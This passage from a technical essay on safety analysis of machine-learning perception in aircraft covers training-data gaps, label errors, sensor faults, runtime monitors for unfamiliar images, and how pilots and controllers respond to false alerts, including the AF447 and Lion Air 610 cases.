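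The same researchers tested what happens when training data leaves out whole types of fault. They simulated a business jet in turbulence and gave its airspeed sensor four kinds of fault: a catastrophic failure, a slow oscillation, extra noise and a slow drift. A decision tree trained only on catastrophic failures recognised that type perfectly but detected none of the other three. In a simpler simulation without turbulence, a tree with the same gap in its training detected 95 per cent of the other faults. A gap in the data therefore causes missed detections only when the unfamiliar faults also differ from the familiar ones in a way that affects the model's output. An analyst who finds a gap still has to test whether it does any harm.

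### Rare events and wrong proportions

A situation can be present in the training data and still have too little influence (T3). Training lowers the average loss over all images. If one image in 1,000 shows a sign half hidden by snow, missing all of those signs raises the network's error rate by at most 0.001, and training may lower the average loss more by improving slightly on ordinary images.

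Developers can counter this by repeating the rare images or giving them more weight, as de Silva and colleagues did because failed readings were much rarer than good ones. But changing the proportions can cause false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blurred red shape is 20 times as likely to appear in an image with a No Entry sign as in one without. If half the training images contain a sign, the probability that an image with the shape contains one is 20 in 21, or 95 per cent. If only one image in 1,000 contains a sign during taxiing, the probability is 20 in 1,019, or 2 per cent. A network that learned the first figure will report a sign whenever the shape appears and be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Developers can correct the network's odds by dividing them by 999, but they need to know how common signs are in service.

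Test data raise the same problem. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) published about 110,000 simulated images of runways at 260 airports. They sampled the aircraft's position and attitude uniformly from the permitted ranges, so steeply banked approaches are as common in the data as level ones. This is sensible for training because it gives the network many difficult views, but a failure rate measured on these images still has to be weighted by the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in service.

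### Wrong labels

The effect of wrong labels (T1) depends on their pattern. If a few labels are wrong at random, the network usually still learns the right answer, because most similar images are labelled correctly. Consistent errors do more damage. If labellers overlook every sign more than 70 metres away, the network learns not to detect distant signs, and the braking system loses the early detections it needs.

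Automatic labelling tends to produce consistent errors. The labels for Chigot and colleagues' real images came from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and the researchers warn that miscalibration or cloud can make these labels wrong. If cloud hides the labelled runway in many images, a network trained on them could start to report runways where the image shows only cloud, which is a false alarm. A miscalibrated position would instead teach the network to place the runway slightly to one side, which is a misleading value.

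Bougacha and colleagues found that the corner positions in the open runway database they started from were typically a few metres off, and that the same coordinates fell in different places in different image sources. For their purposes, an error of a few metres at one corner makes a label unusable. They therefore viewed each runway end from directly above, used a separate neural network to locate the painted threshold markings, and calculated new coordinates for each source. This probably improved the labels a great deal, but a learned component now produces them. If that network consistently placed the corners too far to the left, the training and test labels would contain the same error, and a detector that had learned it would score perfectly on the test.

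Random label errors limit how accurately a test can measure a network's error rate. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail once in 1,000 images, five times as often as the 2 in 10,000 that Pai allows per sign. Developers can recheck every image where the network and the label disagree, but they are much less likely to recheck images where both are wrong in the same way.

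Some labels depend on which answers are defined as correct. Bougacha and colleagues defined a cone of permitted approaches to each runway, and a margin just outside it. They trained one detector to report a runway only when the aircraft was inside its cone. It still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was in the margin. A second detector, trained to report those runways too, found 7,808. When only runways with the aircraft inside the cone counted as correct, the second detector's accuracy was lower (0.63 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), because the test treated its extra detections as false alarms. Those detections might help a pilot who is slightly off course. The safety analysis should define what counts as a false alarm before anyone labels the images.

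### Simulated images

Simulators can cheaply produce images of night and fog with accurate labels, but a network trained on them may learn how the simulator draws a runway (T4). Bougacha and colleagues produced the same scenes with two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator, and three programs that drape satellite pictures over a model of the ground. They trained one detector on each source and tested it on all five. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average performance, and leaving out any one source made it worse.

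Chigot and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They also used X-Plane, though a newer version. Their detector trained only on simulated images scored 59.0 on real daytime photographs, slightly better than the one trained only on real images. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Chigot and colleagues' detector had already learned general image recognition from ordinary photographs, and it was trained on ten times as many runway images as the one trained on real images. More importantly, none of Bougacha and colleagues' five image sources is a real camera, so their experiment shows that X-Plane images differ from satellite pictures, but not that they are less realistic.

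The two studies support training on a mix of real and simulated images and testing on real ones. Chigot and colleagues got their best daytime scores, 64 to 68, with such a mix. The alignment networks have been tested only on images from the simulator that supplied their training data, so their good scores are weak evidence that they would work on real images.

### Tests with the same blind spots

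Overlap between test and training data (T6) makes a poor network look good but does not itself cause misreadings. The network can score well on test images that are the same as, or very similar to, those it was trained on. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but near copies, such as two frames from one video or two approaches to the same runway, are more of a problem.

Bougacha and colleagues put about half their airports in the training set and the rest in the test set, so that no runway appears in both. Chigot and colleagues also tested on airports they had not used for training. Separating the airports prevents a detector from scoring well by memorizing a particular hangar beside a runway.

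Paul and colleagues propose that separate teams develop and qualify the network, using different datasets that they do not share. Developers who know the qualification data may tune the network to pass, and qualifiers who have seen the development data may also be biased.

None of this helps if both teams collect their images in good weather. A test on 26,393 afternoon images, the number from Pai's calculation, would not have detected the afternoon network's trouble at night. To remove this common cause, someone has to list the conditions independently of the images and check both sets of images against the list.

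### What EASA asks for

EASA sets out such checks in Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, on which the proposed third issue builds. Applicants must state their data requirements in advance (objective DA-04) and verify the data against them throughout development (DM-07). The main requirements correspond fairly well to the events in the tree:

| Requirement | What the applicant should show | Event addressed | What can still get through |
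|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data cover the whole operational design domain | T2 | A condition that nobody listed |
| Representativeness | The samples are independent and follow the right distribution | T3, T4 | Rare cases, which stay rare in a faithful sample |
| Accuracy | The team has looked for errors from sensors, sampling, cleaning and labelling, and removed unwanted bias | T1, and partly T4 and T5 | An error common to the training and test labels |
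| Traceability | Each item leads back to its source through steps that others can repeat | None directly, but it helps to find every image with the same fault | A wrong source, correctly recorded |
| Independence | The test set has no data point in common with the training and validation sets | T6 | Neighbouring frames and repeated runways |

A validation set is the data developers use during training to compare versions of a model. EASA also wants test data to be real where possible, with simulated data as a supplement. For less critical systems, EASA may relax the independence requirement and accept some shared data. That could apply to the No Entry warning, whose failure is only minor. But an analyst who needs a failure probability for the tree should not take it from a test set that shares data with the other sets.

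Completeness is the hardest of these to demonstrate. EASA suggests dividing each operating parameter into ranges, which splits the domain into cells, and counting the data points in each cell. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that this becomes very difficult as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with five ranges each produce nearly 10 million cells. A dataset the size of Bougacha and colleagues' would leave about 99 per cent of them empty.

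Checking every pair of parameter values takes fewer images than checking every combination. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA anticipates this kind of coverage in objective LM-16. For the runway sign classifier, with its 1,296 combinations of conditions, about two dozen well-chosen images could include every pair. They would include snow with dusk, and dusk with the longest distance, but might not include all three together.

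The EU-funded project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) looked for better methods of assessing whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are and how well they generalise. According to EASA, it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of 1.475 million euros, and its members were LNE, Airbus Protect and Numalis. Its main finding on completeness was that developers must assess each case separately, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

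One of MLEAP's methods reduces the data to a two- or three-dimensional plot, where clusters and empty areas suggest that some cases are over- or under-represented. This can reveal thin coverage (T3), but it is less suited to detecting a condition that is missing entirely. The axes of the plot come from the data, so a set with no night images may fill the plot evenly and look complete. Another method compares the training and test sets with each other, so it would not detect the lack of night images if both sets had none.

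Developers can also draw the domain around the data they have. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical way to do this, because experts often cannot specify in advance how parameters such as weather and landing speed depend on each other. The method gives each recorded condition a zone of influence, and a new condition belongs to the domain if the combined influence there is strong enough. If the records contain no night flights, night would normally fall outside the domain. This makes the gap in the data an explicit limit on the system's use, but that is an improvement only if something stops the crew from relying on the system after dark. Data will also nearly always pass a completeness check against a domain drawn from them, so the developers would need to check how often real flights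 leave the domain.

Most of these checks miss misleading regularities (T5), because coverage includes only the parameters that someone has listed. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. If every No Entry sign in the training set stands beside a patch of grass, the network may learn to detect the grass. It would then miss signs on bare concrete and raise false alarms at grassy corners, even though a table of weather, distance and time of day showed full coverage. Developers are more likely to catch this if they test at airports they did not use for training, or edit the sign out of a few images to see whether the network still reports it.

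## Faults in the data received in operation

A network trained on complete, correctly labelled images can still give false readings if the data it receives in flight is faulty. The operational branch of the braking system's tree has two events so far: a technician refits the camera at the wrong angle (O1), and the sign stands against a low sun (U1). The table below extends the branch to aircraft sensors in general. The examples are invented and are ordered roughly along a signal's path from the outside world to the network.

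| Event | What goes wrong | Likely result | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | Glare washes out part of the image | Missed sign | Recorded images have a patch of pure white |
| O3 | Dirt, water or ice covers a lens or blocks a probe | Missed sign or misleading value | The same patch appears in every image, or the probe's reading stops following the aircraft's motion |
| O4 | Heat, vibration or age shifts the calibration | Misleading value | The error grows over weeks |
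| O5 | Images drop out or arrive late | Late or missing alert | The time stamps have gaps |
| O6 | The camera keeps sending the same image | Misleading value | The output stays constant while the aircraft moves |
| O7 | Interference corrupts the satellite navigation signal | Misleading position or loss of function | The position departs from the one that the inertial sensors give |
| O8 | A new camera or software version changes the colours or sharpness | Missed signs or false alarms | The errors begin on the date of the change, and every self-test passes |

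*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* analyses a network that locates the corners of a runway in an image, from which a landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels in the corner locations can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres. A slightly bent camera bracket could cause an error of that size while the image still looked normal.

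The effect of late images (O5) is also easy to underestimate. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels 4.6 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the last three of the braking system's twelve images arrive too late to use. The system still needs six detections but has only nine images to get them from. With a miss rate of 0.1 and independent images, it fails to confirm about one sign in 120, compared with one in 20,000 without the delay.

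Corrupted navigation signals (O7) can produce either kind of failure. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that looks normal.

Changed equipment (O8) is probably the hardest of these to trace, because nothing is broken. Paul and colleagues give sensor updates, recalibration and replaced processors as examples of how input can drift from the training data. A network trained on pictures from one camera may misread those from its replacement, even if the new camera is better.

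### Bad, unfamiliar or misread

When a network misses a sign, the repair depends on what was wrong with the input, if anything was.

| Input | Example | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | An insect on the lens covers the sign | A clean, correctly fitted camera would have delivered a different picture | Clean, realign or replace the sensor |
| Valid but unfamiliar data | A clear picture of a sign in snow | The training images contain hardly anything like it | Add such images and retrain, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain |
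| Valid, familiar data that the network misreads | A clear picture of a sign on an ordinary afternoon | The training images contain many like it, and the network misses the sign again when someone replays the image | Change the model, add an independent check, or accept a measured error rate |

Replacing the camera will not correct a misreading by the network, and retraining the network is a poor substitute for cleaning the lens. Training can, however, shift the boundaries between types of fault. If developers train the network on thousands of pictures with rain on the lens, rain is no longer outside its training data, although each of those pictures is still bad data.

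*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs into three groups: those outside the operational design domain, those inside it but unlike the training data, and those like the training data but still misread. This suits the designer of a monitor, since each group needs a different detector. The detector for the first group can be a set of fixed rules, for example on the aircraft's position and attitude, which makes it the easiest to verify. An investigator still has to distinguish dirt from snow, because a detector can reject both for the same reason.

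### Iced probes and agreeing sensors

The usual defence against bad data is to compare several sensors, but weather can make this check fail, as it did on Air France Flight 447, which involved no machine learning. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals temporarily obstructed its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers use this pressure to calculate airspeed. When ice blocks the opening, the pressure in the tube can drain away and the calculated speed drops.

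The speed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. The crew then lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

The comparison partly worked, because it turned a misleading value into a loss of function. The probes did not all ice up in the same way at the same moment, so their readings diverged and the computers stopped relying on them. The aircraft carried three probes so that it would still have a usable speed after one failed, but the same icing conditions affected all three.

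If two of the three probes had iced up in the same way, the correct one would have looked faulty, as happened in the Perpignan accident when angle-of-attack sensors froze. Agreement between sensors is evidence of accuracy only if they are unlikely to go wrong together.

EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* describes a research project that Airbus carried out with TU Delft between November 2022 and November 2024. According to EASA, common causes in recent incidents had affected two or more air data values at once and escaped the existing checks, so wrong airspeeds or angles of attack could enter the flight control laws. The project aimed to collect realistic faults of this kind, including simultaneous, consistent errors in several probes, and to test additional safety nets on a simulated large transport aircraft.

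One of the methods on its list is a virtual sensor, which estimates a value from other measurements. For example, lift equals weight in steady level flight, which gives the airspeed *V* without a pitot probe:

*V* = √(2*W* ÷ (*ρSC*))

Here *W* is the aircraft's weight, *ρ* the air density and *S* the wing area. *C* is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. Because of the square root, a 10 per cent error in *C* changes the speed by only about 5 per cent. Blocked pitot probes would not affect this estimate, but a frozen angle-of-attack sensor would, so an analyst should put icing under both branches of the tree.

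EASA also required that the new safety nets not make the normal flight control laws less available than they are now. A net that rejected correct speed readings would take protections away from crews whose sensors had no fault.

### A simulated aircraft on the centreline

NASA researchers tested how bad and unfamiliar images affect a whole system, using a prototype that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing films the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a simple controller turns the nose wheel. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports flight-simulator runs of the prototype with varied camera brightness and contrast. Each run lasted 1,500 images. Most failed runs ended with the aircraft veering left and rolling onto the grass.

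They also covered part of the image with a black square, 10 pixels wide, to imitate dirt or an insect. The square made little difference in most positions, but drastically reduced performance near the horizon or the front wheel. "Dirt on the lens" is therefore too broad for a basic event. He and colleagues name camera misalignment and image drop-outs as other faults of interest, but did not simulate them.

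The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m., and it did well until early afternoon, when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. Its success rate, defined by whether it stayed within 40 feet of the centreline, then fell very low. A technician would find no fault in the camera, because the shadow was really there.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) turns these findings into rules for a monitor that runs during taxiing. The monitor checks that brightness and haze stay within limits and that nothing blocks a sensitive part of the image for long. It also checks that the network's outputs don't jump around or stay constant. The check for constant outputs should catch a frozen image (O6). The monitor ignores brief violations, which would otherwise cause too many false alarms.

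One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Performance dropped after 1 p.m. in the earlier study and after 2 p.m. in the later one, so the rule seems to allow at least half an hour of operation with the shadow present. The sun's position relative to the runway would be a better limit than the time of day, because the shadow's position depends on the season and the runway's direction.

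### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar input

Rules like these work for conditions that someone has anticipated. An out-of-distribution monitor is meant to detect unanticipated ones by measuring how much an image differs from the training data.

Comparing whole images is impractical. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Monitors therefore reduce each image to a few measurements, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (how irregular the pixel values are). These measurements can reveal that an image is abnormal, but an image with normal values may still be unfamiliar in some way that nobody measured. Cima and colleagues stress that such monitors are statistical tests and cannot give a definite yes or no.

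It also matters whether the monitor checks images before or after they are processed. If software brightens a dark image before the monitor checks it, the brightness looks normal, but the detail lost in the dark is still missing. The runway alignment networks are an extreme case. Their pre-processing gives every image the same average brightness, so a filter that measured average brightness after that step could never detect night.

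A more flexible alternative is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. If it has learned only from the training images, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error serves as a warning. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) reports a test of a related design in a prototype for autonomous taxiing. The design ran in real time and flagged unusual views such as the end of the runway. Its confidence score roughly followed how common each kind of view was in the training data.

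So the score measured how rare a view was, but a network may read a rare view correctly and misread a common one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge monitors by how many incorrect predictions they discard, and that testing them on unfamiliar images alone can identify the wrong monitor as the best.

### What the monitors caught

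Dario and colleagues judged monitors for a runway detector in this way. Their monitor for unfamiliar images measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits. If the limits cut off 1 per cent at each end, for example, the monitor would reject at most 8 per cent of images that resemble the training set.

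They tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways, and then on altered copies of the same images. The detector counted as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that matched the real runway too loosely. The results per 100 images were:

| Images | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
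| Heavy fog | 29 | 28 | 1 | 67 |
| Light noise | 32 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Medium frosted blur | 39 | 6 | 33 | 13 |

In light noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, so it caught every error but also rejected the 68 images that the detector had read correctly. In frosted blur, it rejected about as many images as with no blur, although the detector's errors had nearly doubled. The blur apparently has little effect on the four properties that the monitor measures.

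The most discouraging result is in the first row, where the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the unaltered images and caught 20 per cent of the errors, hardly better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues chose a simple monitor to illustrate the principle, and better ones exist. But their figures show why a high rejection rate is little evidence of safety until someone compares the rejected images with the detector's mistakes.

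Another of their monitors records the range of values in the last layer of the detector's network when the network is right, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside that range. On unaltered images it caught as many errors as the first monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correct readings. In heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82 images out of 100, it caught only 5 of those errors. Noise that causes errors in a network can also cause a monitor that depends on the network's internal values to miss them.

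Dario and colleagues then combined both monitors with a check on the aircraft's position and attitude. Together, the three caught about half of the errors on unaltered images and rejected 31 correct readings per 100. Of the readings that got through, 18 per cent were wrong, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

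### Checking the answer against the runway

A monitor can also check whether the network's output is geometrically consistent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a check from satellite navigation. The network predicts the position of each runway corner in the image and the uncertainty of each prediction. Software then uses the runway's known shape to find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners, and calculates where the corners should appear from that position and attitude. The monitor rejects the result if the predicted corners are too far from the calculated ones, relative to the predicted uncertainty.

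They added this check because the network's own uncertainty estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar images, where the network can be confident and badly wrong. The check catches a single misplaced corner well, because no real view of the runway would produce that shape. It is weaker when all the corners are shifted in a consistent way. The four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six of them, which leaves only two to reveal an inconsistency. If a bent bracket shifts every corner to the left, the result looks almost exactly like a correct view from an aircraft pointing slightly to the right. The check may miss this fault because the corners still agree with each other, as the readings from two probes iced in the same way would.

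*Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a monitor that checks the network's internal features for signs of a runway. Using 34 of 512 features, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test was easy because the negative examples were images cropped so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether the runway is in view. It does not show whether the monitor can detect when a corner of a visible runway is misplaced by several pixels, an error to which the landing calculation is sensitive.

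### Exchanging a wrong output for none

When a monitor rejects an image, the system still has to do something without it. In the runway alignment system, a rejected image produces no output. The tree for one perception unit without its input filter looks like this:

- The unit sends a wrong correction (OR)
  - The network misreads a familiar image
  - The network misreads an unfamiliar image
- The unit sends nothing
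  - The camera or processor stops

The filter adds a condition to each cause of a wrong correction, and two new causes of silence:

- The unit sends a wrong correction (OR)
  - The network misreads a familiar image AND the filter accepts it
  - The network misreads an unfamiliar image AND the filter accepts it
- The unit sends nothing (OR)
  - The camera or processor stops
  - The filter rejects an unfamiliar image
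  - The filter rejects a familiar image

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of images are unfamiliar, and that the network misreads half of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The filter rejects 90 per cent of unfamiliar images and 3 per cent of familiar ones, whether or not the network would have read them correctly. For every 10,000 images, and leaving hardware faults aside:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
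|---|---|---|
| Wrong corrections | 198 | 105 |
| No correction | 0 | 474 |

The filter removes 93 wrong corrections but also discards 381 right ones. Most of the remaining wrong corrections come from familiar images, while the filter is designed to detect unfamiliar ones.

A single rejected image may not matter, since the aircraft could briefly steer by the previous correction. The top event should therefore state how long corrections must be missing. Having three units also helps less than it seems to, because a first snowfall gives all of them unfamiliar images at once, as does a new type of camera if technicians replace all three cameras on the same day.

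Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how severe each failure is. Cima and colleagues classified the failures of a traffic detector, once as an aid to a pilot and once in an aircraft that avoids traffic by itself. The table sets their classes, for the case where another aircraft poses a threat, beside those that Paul and colleagues gave the alignment system:

| System | Misleading output | Loss of output |
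|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector that advises a pilot | Hazardous if the crew gets no warning of the fault | Minor if the system announces the loss |
| Traffic detector in an autonomous aircraft | Catastrophic | Hazardous if the system announces the loss |
| Runway alignment system | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

For the pilot's traffic detector, a filter can turn a hazardous failure into a minor one, provided that the crew learns that the detector's output has been lost. If the output stops without an alert, the failure is hazardous again. For the alignment system, the filter makes one catastrophic event less likely and another more likely. With the invented numbers above, it would increase the total probability of catastrophe if each loss of output lasted long enough to matter. A team that reported only the drop in wrong corrections would miss the added risk from lost output.

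The alignment system therefore needs a backup for when the filter rejects an image. When dirt covers a part of the image that is critical for the first network, He and Schumann's monitor switches to a second network that performs worse overall but tolerates dirt better. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback takes control. In the fault tree, steering is then lost only if the filter rejects the image AND the second network is unsuitable AND the fallback fails.

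Cima and colleagues doubt that a simple fallback always exists. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but a runway may be the wrong place to stop. They add that even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, however frequent, and would not make the network perform its function.

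## Failures between people and the automation

People appear in two places in the braking system's fault tree. The technician's mistake of refitting the camera at the wrong angle is below the missed sign, as one of its causes. The pilot is above it, as a barrier that must also fail before the aircraft passes the sign.

### Causes and barriers

A landing monitor that computes a stopping distance has a similar tree. The events here are invented:

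- The aircraft runs off the end of the runway after a misleading stopping distance (AND)
  - The monitor shows a distance that is too short (OR)
    - P1: a technician has left a sensor on the wrong setting
    - P2: a pilot has entered the wrong aircraft weight
    - The network misjudges correct data
  - The crew does not correct for it (OR)
    - P3: the crew does not notice that the distance is implausible
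    - P4: the crew notices too late to abandon the landing

The crew comes in through the AND gate, so its share of uncorrected cases multiplies the probability of a misleading value.

Suppose a system gives a false reading in 2 of 10,000 flights and the crew misses 1 in 10 of them. Harm then follows in 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00002 of flights, or 2 in 100,000. If the crew comes to rely on the system and misses half of its false readings, harm follows in 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 of flights, or 1 in 10,000, which is five times as often even though the system has not changed.

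Making the system more accurate can even increase the risk. If developers halve the false readings to 1 in 10,000 flights, but the crew relaxes and misses half of them instead of a tenth, harm rises from 2 to 5 in every 100,000 flights. An analyst who kept the crew's miss rate fixed at 1 in 10 would report that the risk had halved.

People can also switch an alert off. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air 610 accident, mentions an earlier flight on which a stick shaker started after take-off. This device shakes the control column to warn of a stall. About 40 minutes later the crew pulled its circuit breaker to stop the noise and let the warning on the other side work normally. In the terms used here, that is a loss of function, and it does little harm while the crew remembers it. To a later crew that nobody has told, the silence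 would suggest that the aircraft is not near a stall.

### Reliance and compliance

Pilots and controllers *rely* on an alerting system when they take its silence to mean all is well, and *comply* with it when they act on its alerts. Over-reliance is more reliance than the system's record justifies. Distrust mostly takes the form of too little compliance.

A good system encourages over-reliance because it gives people little practice catching its mistakes. At Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year and passes two No Entry signs on each would encounter a missed sign about once every six years.

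*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of conflicting traffic. The experimenters varied the alert threshold, the number of alert levels and the form of the alerts, such as sound. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less with the alerts but did better at the tracking task.

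The students probably tracked better for two reasons. Those who ignored alerts lost less time to them. A threshold low enough to cause many false alerts also misses few real conflicts, so the students could rely on the display to watch the traffic until it alerted them. In the braking system's tree, a similar change of threshold would make the crew more likely both to dismiss an alert (H3) and to be looking at something inside the cockpit (H1).

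### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe cases, and suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 cases:

| | Cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 99 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9 per cent, are right. Catching every hazard would raise this to just 9.1 per cent. To make half of the alerts right, developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1 per cent.

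A pilot who has learned that ten alerts out of eleven are false has good reason to hesitate over the next one. Telling crews to trust the system won't change how often its alerts are false. A higher detection threshold would reduce false alerts, but the system would also miss more hazards.

Air traffic controllers' radar systems predict where aircraft are heading and raise a conflict alert if two seem likely to come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 such alerts from a system covering upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. A detector as accurate as the one in the table would produce the same proportion of false alerts if about 1 case in 15,000 were hazardous, though the study found that technical problems also contributed.

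Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 per cent of en route conflict alerts and 91 per cent of en route low-altitude warnings in the United States were nuisances. They based these figures partly on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert need not be false, since the term also covers alerts about conflicts that the controller has already resolved.

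### How controllers respond to false alerts

So many false alerts might lead controllers to ignore true ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic, analysing aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts, of which 45 per cent were false. The share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent between control centres, so they could compare centres with many false alerts to those with few.

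Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came because they were watching the traffic themselves. Their attention was therefore a barrier that did not depend on the alert.

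*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined. Many of the alerts were very brief. An unanswered alert may mean that the controller distrusts the system, but it may also mean that the controller has already acted or that there was nothing to do.

The result is reassuring but limited. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. Even if controllers handled all of these properly, the rule of thumb for trials without a failure means that they could still ignore up to about 1 true alert in 90. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers relied on the system more and complied with it less when a conflict was hard to visualise. Controllers most need help with these conflicts.

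The student pilots and the controllers behaved differently, probably because their tasks differed. The students had another task and used the alert to decide when to look at the traffic. Watching traffic is a controller's main task. If a learned component took over part of that watching, controllers might start to behave more like the students, and the 2009 findings would no longer be a safe guide to how controllers behave.

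### Tracing advice on a landing sequence

Advice creates more ways to fail than an alert does, because the controller has to understand it before using it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for finding such failures during design:

1. Draw the activity as a diagram, with a separate lane for each person or machine.
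2. Mark every point where information or a decision passes between a person and the machine.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of those points.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The diagram shows the person and the machine as separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The list of failure types covers whether people use the output as the designer intended, how accurate the output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

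Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented system that advises controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

One failure in the paper is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The paper gives two possible causes. The traffic may be close to the limits of what the system can handle, or the recommended sequence may keep changing in response to small changes in the data. As a result, the controller may stop consulting the system (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse).

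A controller might ignore a correct landing sequence recommended by the system. A tree with "the system recommends a wrong sequence" at the top would leave this failure out, because the recommendation is not a false reading. The analyst needs a top event that covers the controller's decision, such as "the aircraft in difficulty lands later than it could have". The tree would then include both a wrong recommendation that the controller follows and a correct one that the controller ignores.

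Tracing backwards also suggests where to make the repair. Suppose two sequences differ by only a second or two of total delay, so that each radar update puts a different one first. The developer could make the system keep its current recommendation until another would cut total delay by, say, 30 seconds, which would be a better repair than training controllers to read faster. This would add a little delay but give the controller time to read the advice.

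Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the fifth step and no probabilities. Their method is better at finding events that belong in a tree than at ranking them.

### Lion Air 610: the false reading

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software with no machine learning, had acted on a false reading from a sensor. Investigators have documented in detail how the false reading arose and why the crew could not contain its effects.

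The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concludes that a repair shop in the United States had most likely miscalibrated it in 2017. The shop used a measuring instrument with a switch for relative or absolute angles, and had no written instructions for setting the switch. With the switch on "relative", a technician could miscalibrate the sensor, and the final test would not reveal the error if the switch was still in that position. An analyst who puts "wrong calibration" and "the test does not reveal it" under an AND gate should therefore show the switch setting as a cause of both.

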